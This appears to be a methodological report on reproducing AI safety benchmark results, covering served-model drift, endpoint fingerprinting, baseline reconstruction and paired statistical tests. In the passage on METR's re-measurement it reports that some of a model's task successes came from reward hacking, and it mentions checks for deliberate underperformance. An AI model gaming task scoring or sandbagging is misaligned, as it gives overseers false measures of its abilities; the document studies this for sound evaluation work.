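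One person ran the experiment on one alias through one router, with one response per request in each run at a temperature of 1. OpenRouter supplied the labels for the two Google services, and nobody has verified them independently. The researcher checked only 32 responses by hand, though their labels all matched. The prompts were designed to elicit compliance, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The experiment shows that a gap this large is possible, but not how common such gaps are.

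Results can differ just as sharply between a model's website and its API. Scarso and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 attempts on the website but gave it a score of 25 in all 20 attempts through the API. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average score of 75 through the API, while the website returned 0 in 13 of 15 attempts. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction because the reasoning versions of Grok gave moderate scores with explanations. A safety benchmark run through an API may therefore be a poor guide to what people see on the company's website.

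For open models, the route usually means the hosting company. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such hosts, lists safety wrappers, context limits and weight compression among the things that vary between them. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Together AI serves in a compressed format called MXFP4 and Groq serves at a precision it doesn't disclose. Filters can differ for closed models too. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

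### Linking a published result to a served version

An outsider who wants to use a company's published safety results needs to know that they describe the system now answering requests. Two audits in 2026 checked whether outsiders can confirm this from public documentation, and neither found a provider for which they can.

Abraham and Bucknall covered nine developers with their own APIs and seven hosting companies. The findings for the nine developers were:

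| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety results across versions | 6 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives safety scores for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an outsider who reruns a test on the API and gets a different result can't tell whether it contradicts the report.

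Anthropic is the one partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Even when a developer names the snapshot, users must rely on the provider's word that the API serves it with the same instructions and filters.

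Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices much more consistently than changes to existing models. Only two developers flag changes that are relevant to safety.

The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also presented at ICML in 2026, reviewed seven developers and six hosting companies. It checked whether each one named the version of the model that was evaluated, showed a version identifier in the API, and explained clearly which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 consistently did all three. The audit also ran small tests of deployed systems, including one that repeated deterministic prompts over 30 days, and found that behaviour could vary with endpoint, language and time. It could not determine the cause of these differences because no public information linked the deployed system to a particular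 evaluated version.

These audits measure disclosure, so a zero in the table doesn't mean a provider secretly changes its models. The scores in *Silent Updates* come from a single rater, although a co-author checked the supporting evidence. Still, a missing link prevents an outsider from verifying a result, whether or not anything has changed.

Better disclosure is technically possible for at least part of the system. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps older versions available under their hashes. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the host is serving an identical copy. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosting companies that publishes the precision of the models it hosts.

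Independent testing could replace some of this documentation, but developers' terms of service may discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad rules against using the service to compete.

### Detecting a change with repeated prompts

Without reliable documentation, an evaluator can send the same prompts regularly and watch for changes in the responses. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system called Stability Monitor that does this automatically. It works in four steps:

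1. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the model several times each, 800 short requests in total, and converts every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The result is called a fingerprint.
2. It takes a new fingerprint every few hours and measures its distance from the first one.
3. It shuffles the responses from both fingerprints at random many times, to see how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.
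4. It adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints. When there is enough, it records a change and starts again with the latest fingerprint as the baseline.

The measure of distance compares how far apart responses are between the two fingerprints with how far apart they are within each one. For a single prompt it is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

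where $X$ and $X'$ are two responses from the old fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new one. The total distance is the sum over all prompts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or answer the lock question, with a refusal scored as 1 and an answer as 0. If the model used to refuse with probability $p$ and now refuses with probability $q$, the formula reduces to $E = 2(p-q)^2$. A fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 40% gives a distance of 0.32, and a fall from 80% to 76% gives 0.0032. The second fall is a tenth as large but gives a hundredth of the distance, so small changes take much longer to detect.

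In validation tests, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time. Stability Monitor detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or compressed weights on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours at the test's hourly rate, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

They also monitored commercial hosts of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every new fingerprint from the host DeepInfra registered as a change, while none from Moonshot, the model's developer, did. The fingerprints were also distinctive enough to identify the host. An evaluator could probably use the same method to test whether an alias has been repointed, by checking which dated snapshot its fingerprint most resembles.

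The system can't identify the cause of a change. In December 2025 it flagged a host called Parasail, which then confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. From the outside, the alarm could equally have meant new weights or a new system prompt. A host that spreads its requests over different kinds of hardware may also trigger alarms constantly, even though there was no single moment of change.

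A change in the fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean a change in safety. The hardware switch at Parasail, for example, may have had no effect on refusals. And a new filter that blocks only protein-design requests wouldn't change the fingerprint unless the fixed prompts included such requests. To monitor safety, an evaluator also needs to repeat safety items, including borderline ones, because a model that always refuses an item may keep refusing it after a small change.

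Kaplan developed a more targeted method that tests for particular tendencies, such as compliance with harmful requests. It begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. To cause drift, Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful answers. In a preliminary run with seven categories of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two categories clearly did, so a single average could hide the kind of change an evaluator is looking for.

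The reasoning setting could also hide the effect of harmful training. With reasoning on, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. If a provider later shortened or disabled reasoning to save money, users could see a sudden change in behaviour that actually came from an earlier update.

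## Reconstructing a published baseline

When a new run of a benchmark disagrees with the published score, the cause could be the items, the harness, the judge, random variation or a change in the served system. To reconstruct the baseline, an evaluator finds out how the original team produced its score and then swaps in one part of the new method at a time. The steps are, in order:

1. Find the exact items, including the version of the benchmark and any items that the original team left out.
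2. Find the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any worked examples.
3. Find the model identifier, the route (API, website or hosting company) and the date of the run.
4. Find the generation settings, such as the temperature, length limit and reasoning mode.
5. Find the judge, its version and its instructions.
6. Find out how the original harness scored empty, blocked and failed responses.
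7. If the original responses still exist, score them with the new judge.
8. Send the items to the model again and score the new responses.
9. Repeat step 8 several times and compare the remaining gap with the variation between runs.

Scoring the old responses comes before generating new ones because, with the text fixed, only the judge and the scoring rules can change the score. It also requires few resources and no access to the old model.

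### Recovering the original method

The first six steps are mostly reading, and the documents can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model) gave wrong figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the right figures in the *Claude 4.1 System Card* four weeks before it corrected the original on 2 September 2025, so two official versions of the same result were online during that time.

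Published settings can also be wrong. On 28 May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a limit of one million tokens for one evaluation. Six days later, Anthropic changed this to an unlimited token budget. Anyone who started a reconstruction in between would have used the wrong limit, so it helps to record the date of the document as well as the date of the run.

You can't tell from the benchmark's name which items and correct answers the original team used. For example, an early version of Li and colleagues' code filled in missing human ratings on ToxiGen with an AI classifier's scores. The corrected version drops the items without human ratings.

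Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety results, shows how much a wrong guess about the system prompt can change a result. One test measures how often Claude acknowledges other points of view. Anthropic ran it both through the API and on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints.

| | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
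| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |

An evaluator who tests Sonnet 5.5 through the API should find that it scores about 4 points lower than Sonnet 5. If they compared the API result with the claude.ai baseline, the drop would appear to be 11.5 points. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than Sonnet 5.

The same model may also score differently through different APIs. Tau-bench tests agents with simulated users, and Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on the benchmark differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API implementation and a widely used standard format.

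Some published rates combine several settings. The Claude 4.1 card gives overall harmless-response rates of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4, which appear to combine runs with and without extended reasoning. A run in only one mode would measure something slightly different.

Missing responses can be hard to spot because a percentage doesn't show its denominator. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 coding problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

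Before interpreting any gap, the evaluator should reproduce a well-established score to check that the new harness works. Epoch AI does this when it tries a new hosting company. The maintainers of inspect_evals do it for every benchmark they add, with the 5% tolerance mentioned earlier. However, Abbas and colleagues report that contributors often save money by testing only 10% to 20% of the items.

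A check on a small sample can miss serious errors. Suppose the published refusal rate is 90% on 400 items, a contributor tests 40 of them at random, and the check allows a difference of up to 5 percentage points. A perfect implementation would fail about one time in six, and one that scored 10 points too low would still pass about a quarter of the time. The check can catch badly broken code, but passing it doesn't rule out a gap of several points between two harnesses.

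### Splitting an eleven-point gap

Suppose a developer published a refusal rate of 92% on 400 items, and a new run gives 81%. The developer also released the original responses, and the new judge counts 85% of them as refusals. (These numbers are invented.) The gap of 11 points then divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{92 - 85}_{\text{judge}} + \underbrace{85 - 81}_{\text{generation}} = 7 + 4$$

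The 7 points are a net change of 28 verdicts. The new judge may have changed more than 28, for example by switching 40 refusals to non-refusals and 12 non-refusals to refusals. Reading the changed cases would show whether it applies a different definition of refusal or just makes more mistakes.

The 4 points attributed to generation combine the effects of different settings, changes in the served system and noise. To separate them, the evaluator can restore the original settings one at a time and run the dated snapshot alongside the alias if the provider still offers both.

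To judge whether noise could explain the 4-point difference, the evaluator needs to know how often verdicts change between identical runs. If 12% of verdicts change, the method described earlier implies that two single runs on 400 items would rarely differ by more than 3.5 points. Averaging five new runs lowers this threshold to 2.7 points, and more runs can't lower it below about 2.4 because the original score comes from a single run. The 4-point difference is therefore probably real, though with only 100 items it could easily be noise.

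The split also depends on which part the evaluator replaces first. Suppose the developer's old judge is still available and counts 90% of the new responses as refusals.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 92% | 85% |
| New responses | 90% | 81% |

The split depends on the order of replacement, and both calculations are correct. Replacing the judge first attributes 7 points to the judge and 4 to generation, as before. Replacing the responses first attributes 2 points to generation (92 to 90) and 9 to the judge (90 to 81).

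This can happen when the judges treat partial answers differently. Suppose the old judge counts them as refusals and the new one doesn't. The original responses contain 340 clear refusals and 28 partial answers, and the new ones contain 324 and 36. Switching judges therefore removes 28 refusals from the first set but 36 from the second. The extra 8, or 2 points, can't be attributed to either change alone because they arise only when both the judge and the responses change.

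Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for the judge and 3 for generation. That is a reasonable summary if someone needs a single split, but publishing all four percentages is more informative. Each additional part to replace doubles the number of combinations. With three parts, such as the judge, the system prompt and the model version, there are eight to run and six possible orders.

### METR's re-measurement

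METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has published real results with the same problem. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The method of reconstruction is the same as for refusal, although the two measures are unrelated.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes that METR made together. It enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, after adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It also moved from Vivaria, software that it had built itself, to Inspect. For OpenAI's o3, METR reported all four combinations:

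| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The total increase is 25 minutes, but whether the software raises or lowers the figure depends on which change is made first. If the software is changed first, it lowers the figure by 16 minutes and the tasks then raise it by 41. If the tasks are changed first, they raise it by 22 minutes and the software then raises it by 3.

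Some of this could be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide: roughly 40 to 150 minutes for the lowest of the four estimates. But the intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set, and the tasks stay the same when only the software changes. When METR compared o3's scores task by task on the old set, o3 performed significantly better under Vivaria. METR suspects that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the software's prompts and tools.

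METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The re-measured estimate, with new tasks and new software, was 320 minutes. The old tasks on the new software gave 270 minutes, so the software change accounts for a fall of 19 minutes and the task change for a rise of 50. METR didn't report a result for the new tasks on the old software, so the split can't be calculated in the other order. The total change of 31 minutes is small compared with the new interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

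The 320-minute estimate also soon needed correcting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model that converts individual task results into a time horizon. Fixing it lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% and affected older models less. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its estimate would fall to 256 minutes. Evaluators who have kept the task results can easily correct this kind of error because they don't need to run the models again.

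Re-scoring stored runs can change an estimate even more. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the same runs gave an estimate of about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

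METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, has a dated log of additions and corrections that readers can use to tell whether an old figure predates the March 2026 fix.

### When the model or the responses are gone

METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to work with the new software, and some had never been near the frontier. METR ran the new tasks on one early version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview, using the old software, before OpenAI withdrew the models. Any evaluator who plans to change harness could likewise rerun older models while they are still available.

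What an evaluator can do after a model has gone depends on whether the original responses survive.

| Old snapshot | Original responses | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Released | All nine steps |
| Retired | Released | Score the old responses with the new judge |
| Available | Not released | Generate new responses and score them with both judges, if the old judge is also available |
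| Retired | Not released | Only indirect estimates from other models |

An evaluator who has the old model's responses but not its snapshot can still compare it with a new model by scoring both with the same judge, as long as the new model receives the same prompts and settings. The evaluator can no longer test the old model with other prompts or measure how much its score varies between runs.

An evaluator who has the snapshot but not the original responses can try to reproduce the published number by running the snapshot with the original settings and judge. In the invented example, this gives 90%, close to the published 92%. The new judge then gives 81% on these new responses, so the evaluator would attribute 9 points to the change of judge. Someone who had the original responses but not the old judge would attribute 7. Two careful teams could therefore publish different explanations of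 the same gap because they had different materials. Both would also depend on the provider's version label, which outsiders usually can't verify. The old judge may also be a hosted model that its provider has changed or withdrawn.

If both the snapshot and the responses are gone, one option is to rerun another model from the original results table that is still available and see how far its score has moved. The same correction may not apply to the missing model, however. METR's re-measurement lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% but raised GPT-5's by 55%. Li and colleagues saw smaller differences between models when they fixed the bugs in their harness. Yi's scores rose by 3.5 points on average, while Qwen's and Mistral's fell by about 1 point or less. Rerunning several models would at least show how much the correction varies. If it varies a lot, the old score is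 best reported as a historical figure and not used to calculate differences.

### Baselines that developers rerun

Developers can usually still run their older models, and OpenAI often retests its own alongside a new one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its GPT-5 card and two cards from 2026 state that the older models' scores come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. An outsider who fails to reproduce a baseline from one of these cards may have tested the launch snapshot, while OpenAI tested a later one.

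The differences are not always slight. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and its judge scores each reply against criteria written for that conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) both report HealthBench scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table shows these scores before the length adjustment that OpenAI introduced in April.

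| | Score, March | Score, April | Average length, March | Average length, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 2,676 characters | 2,645 characters |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 55.7% | 3,311 characters | 2,275 characters |

OpenAI says it switched to an updated implementation of HealthBench and recomputed the older scores. GPT-5.4's replies also became almost a third shorter on average, which a change of judge can't explain. Something about how the model produced them probably changed, such as a setting, the system prompt or the model version. A new way of counting characters is less likely, because GPT-5.2's average length hardly changed.

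In its length adjustment, OpenAI estimates that 500 extra characters raise a HealthBench score by 2.99 points. By that rough measure, the shorter replies would explain about 6.2 of the 6.9 points that GPT-5.4 lost, but only 0.2 of the 2.6 that GPT-5.2 lost. GPT-5.2's drop probably has another cause, such as a change in the judge.

GPT-5.5 scored 58.4% in April, before the length adjustment. That is 4.2 points worse than GPT-5.4's March score but 2.7 points better than GPT-5.4's April score, so the choice of baseline determines whether GPT-5.5 appears to be an improvement. The April score is the right baseline because only that comparison uses the same implementation for both models.

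Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced its entire benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) with a harder, multi-turn one, and ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on it too. The jailbreak scores in the GPT-5.4 system card can therefore be compared with one another, but not with those in earlier cards.

OpenAI sometimes publishes a score it knows is misleading and explains why in a note in the model's system card. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused the low score, although its policies allow such translations. A reconstruction whose judge accepts these translations should therefore give a higher score than the published one.

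Even a developer may fail to reproduce its own model's behaviour. For one evaluation of GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised user conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 regenerate the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. As a check, it also had GPT-5.4 regenerate its own replies. The rates of unsafe and deceptive replies differed from those in the original conversations, even though the model was nominally the same. OpenAI cites changes over time in its data processing and the difficulty of recreating the context of a real conversation, and calls the method experimental.

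Any evaluator with access to the old snapshot can run the same kind of check. If the old model scores differently in the new setup, at least part of the gap between its old score and a new model's score comes from the setup.

### What to publish

A report that recorded all of the first six steps would spare later evaluators most of this work. Two proposals from 2026 list what such a report should include. The GRID card, from Li and colleagues, is a form for one model on one benchmark. OpenAI's playbook covers independent evaluations of advanced models more broadly, including agents that use tools.

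| Information | GRID card | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | No separate field | Whether it compares systems, estimates a model's maximum ability or tests safeguards |
| Model | A hash of the weights and their compression | The model, its reasoning setting, its tools and its safeguards |
| Method | Template, decoding, worked examples and scoring path | The harness and how the evaluator drew out the result |
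| Budget | No separate field | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Effect of other settings | Lowest, average and highest score across a named set of configurations | No separate item |
| Problems with validity | A list of what the evaluator did not vary | Checks for reward hacking, refusals, contamination and deliberate underperformance |
| Original responses | No field | Not listed |

The GRID card is more useful for reconstructing a simple benchmark score because it has fields for the exact settings. Most refusal benchmarks would still need additions to the card. It has no field for the instructions to a language model judge, since Li and colleagues didn't use a judge, and a hash of the weights doesn't help with a commercial model whose weights are secret. Li and colleagues suggest that a version for official use should also cover system prompts, filters, routing, API version and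 region.

OpenAI's list suits agents better, partly because it includes the budget. The playbook cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Reconstructing such a test without the original budget would be close to meaningless. But the playbook mostly treats refusals as something that can hide a model's abilities, and it leaves open how to evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave. It also comes from a company whose products are under test. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least one run of its models with Codex, its coding agent.

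The most important omission from both lists is the original responses, because step 7 is impossible without them. Li and colleagues have committed to releasing the raw text, extracted label and item number for every response in their study with the final version of their paper, along with the code and a record of the software environment. They admit that they have not yet solved the problem at that level. For benchmarks of harmful requests, some responses may be too dangerous to publish, and an evaluator might have to share them privately.

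Li and colleagues also raise two objections to relying on disclosure. The first is that disclosed settings may not be enough to reproduce a score, as in their comparison of three packages, where the stated settings were identical. Publishing the package version and the final text of each prompt would settle many of the choices those settings left open.

The second objection is that an honest report can still be selective. Li and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA in 48 configurations, and with a pass mark of 50%, it passed in 24. A company that needed to pass could choose one of those 24 and disclose every setting truthfully. The GRID card includes the range of scores across other configurations, which should expose this, but the company also chooses which configurations to include in the range.

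Having someone else make these choices would be a partial remedy. Li and colleagues want pass marks to be set externally, and suggest that an authority other than the company making the claim should govern any official version of the card. Another partial remedy is to fix the choices before seeing any results. For comparisons between models, OpenAI's playbook recommends either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. Li and colleagues recorded the rules for their own configurations in a version-controlled file so that later changes would be visible. They didn't register the rules with an outside body, so readers have to take their word for when the rules were set.

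## What comparing two models item by item achieves

An evaluator who still has access to an older model can often rerun it alongside the new model instead of reconstructing its baseline. Both models answer the same items in the same harness, and the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. The average of these differences is called the paired difference.

The average item-by-item difference between two models always equals the difference between their overall rates in that run, so matching the items doesn't change the size of the difference. Matching usually gives a smaller margin of error, and using one harness removes any error that the harness adds equally to both models. An evaluator can have one benefit without the other. For example, running each model on its own random half of the items in one harness removes the shared error but doesn't reduce the margin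 of error.

### What cancels inside one harness

A simple way to write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ is as a sum of five parts:

$$Y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \eta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, and $\eta_h$ is the amount by which the harness raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is any further effect that the harness has on this model in particular, and $\varepsilon_{mh}$ is noise. If models A and B both run in harness $h$, the difference between them is

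$$Y_{Ah} - Y_{Bh} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Bh}) + \text{noise}$$

The harness effect has gone. If B's score comes from another harness, $g$, the difference is

$$Y_{Ah} - Y_{Bg} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\eta_h - \eta_g) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Bg}) + \text{noise}$$

and the gap between the two harnesses counts as a gap between the models.

Suppose that the overall refusal rate is 85%, A is 2 points above it and B is 2 points below. Harness 1 adds 4 points to every model and Harness 2 subtracts 4. The first two columns of the table show the scores with no interaction. The last two show what happens if Harness 1 also favours A by 3 points and B loses 3, while Harness 2 does the opposite. (All these numbers are invented.)

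| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 1, with interaction | Harness 2, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| Model B | 87% | 79% | 84% | 82% |
| A minus B | +4 | +4 | +10 | −2 |

In the case with no interaction, A refuses 4 points more than B in either harness. But if A's developer runs A in Harness 2, gets 83%, and compares it with B's published 87% from Harness 1, B appears to refuse 4 points more than A. The 8-point gap between the harnesses causes this reversal, and running more items would not correct it.

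Comparing two models item by item removes any overall harness effect, but it does not remove an interaction, where the harness affects the two models differently. With an interaction, two harnesses can give opposite results about which model refuses more, even when both paired comparisons are done properly. An evaluator with only one harness cannot detect this, because the interaction looks exactly like a difference between the models. How large these interactions are in practice has to be measured.

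The sum also assumes that a harness can move every score by the same number of points. This can't hold near 0% or 100%, since no harness can add 8 points to a refusal rate of 95%. For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians often instead add the effects on the scale of log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If one harness gives refusal rates of 95% and 90%, and another lowers both models' log-odds by 1.5, the new rates are 81% and 67%. The gap grows from 5 points to 14 even though both models' log-odds fall by the same amount. Some of what looks like an interaction in percentage points may therefore come from one harness giving lower scores overall.

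*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models of this kind for benchmark results. These models can also estimate how difficult each item is.

### One gap with two margins of error

Suppose that A and B answer the same 400 harmful prompts, and that A refuses 340 and B refuses 320.

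| | B refuses | B doesn't refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 310 | 30 | 340 |
| A doesn't refuse | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The refusal rates are 85% and 80%, a difference of 5 points. To see how precise this is, let $a$ be 1 if A refuses a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the same for B. The variance of the difference is the average squared distance of $a-b$ from its mean. Multiplying out the square gives

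$$\text{Var}(a-b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(a,b)$, is positive when the models tend to refuse the same prompts, as most models do because some requests are more blatantly harmful than others. In the example, both models refuse 77.5% of the prompts. If their refusals were unrelated, they would both refuse 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The covariance is the gap between these shares, 0.095, so the variance is

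$$0.1275 + 0.1600 - 2(0.095) = 0.0975$$

Counting disagreements gives the same answer. The difference $a-b$ is +1 on 30 prompts, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. The average of its square is 40/400, or 0.10, and subtracting the square of its mean, 0.05², leaves a variance of 0.0975.

The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of prompts. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and uses a variance of 0.2875.

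| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 1.6 points | 1.9 to 8.1 points |
| Unpaired | 2.7 points | −0.3 to 10.3 points |

Only the paired interval excludes zero. The unpaired analysis treats the models as if each had answered its own random set of 400 prompts, so it allows for the possibility that A's prompts were easier to refuse. That couldn't have happened here because both models answered the same prompts. With separate sets, each model would need about 1,180 prompts to match the paired analysis's precision.

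### Why two published averages are not a pair

If one paper reports that A refused 85% of the 400 prompts and another reports that B refused 80%, a reader can subtract the averages but can't calculate the paired interval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on evaluating AI systems that write software, points out that two averages aren't enough to recover the covariance.

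The standard error of the difference can vary widely even when the two models' averages stay the same. Refusal totals of 340 for model A and 320 for model B could come from 20 disagreements that all favour A, or from 140 that split 80 to 60. In the first case, the standard error is 1.1 points and the evidence of a difference would be overwhelming. In the second, it is 2.9 points, slightly larger than the unpaired figure, and the confidence interval includes zero.

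Readers can still compare two independently reported scores if each comes with its standard error, even when the evaluators used different random subsets of the items. But this comparison has the larger, unpaired margin of error. It also assumes that both evaluators measured the same thing, so any difference between their harnesses can affect the measured difference between the models. Publishing the verdict on every item would let a later evaluator calculate the covariance between the two models' results, but it wouldn't remove a harness effect if the second model ran on a different harness.

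### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree, because the prompts on which they agree, 360 in the example, don't help to decide which model refuses more. If the models were equally likely to refuse, each of the 40 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, with heads meaning that only A refuses. The p-value is the chance that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10.

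With $b$ prompts on which only A refuses and $c$ on which only B does, the usual approximation is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{40} = 10$$

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0016. A difference this lopsided would rarely arise by chance.

Papers use different versions of the test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the formula above. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) first subtracts 1 from the size of the gap, to correct for approximating whole counts with a smooth curve. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. The choice of version matters more when there are few disagreements. The last column of the table uses an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), in which only one method is right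 on 8 of 20 tasks and only the other is right on 1.

| Version | p-value, 30 against 10 | p-value, 8 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple approximation | 0.0016 | 0.020 |
| With the correction | 0.0027 | 0.046 |
| Exact | 0.0022 | 0.039 |

Two very safe models are likely to disagree on few prompts. Suppose models A and B each refuse about 99% of 400 harmful prompts and disagree on five, all of which only A refuses. The exact p-value is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Getting below the threshold would take at least six disagreements, even if all of them favored A. A benchmark that both models nearly always pass may therefore be unable to show which is safer, even if it has hundreds of prompts.

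The p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference is. If the same 30 and 10 disagreements came from 4,000 prompts, McNemar's test would give the same result, but the gap would be half a percentage point instead of five.

Standard intervals are unreliable when there are few items or few disagreements between the models, because they assume that errors follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against these intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items and gives a Bayesian alternative for paired results. This method draws thousands of possible pairs of true rates, with a correlation between the models, weights each draw by how well it fits the two-by-two table, and reports the range that covers 95% of the weight. The result depends somewhat on the starting assumptions, including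 a guess that the models' results are positively correlated.

### Miller's recommendations

Most of these methods are decades old, but benchmark papers often ignored them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, makes five main recommendations: reporting a standard error with each score, adjusting it when items come in related groups, reducing the noise in each item's score, comparing models by their paired differences, and calculating in advance how small a difference the benchmark can detect.

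The guide treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger pool, and the standard error describes how much the score would vary with a different sample. This is only roughly true of safety benchmarks, because their developers write or select the prompts deliberately. A confidence interval for the difference between two models on HarmBench applies to prompts like those in HarmBench, and may not hold for real users' requests.

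Related items are probably the most neglected problem. Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage, or translations of one question, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right. They then provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. For a paired difference, with $d_i$ for the difference on item $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average, Miller's adjusted standard error is equivalent to

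$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the groups, or clusters. Deviations in the same direction within a cluster add up before squaring, which makes the total larger.

Using real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that this adjustment multiplied the standard error of a single score by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

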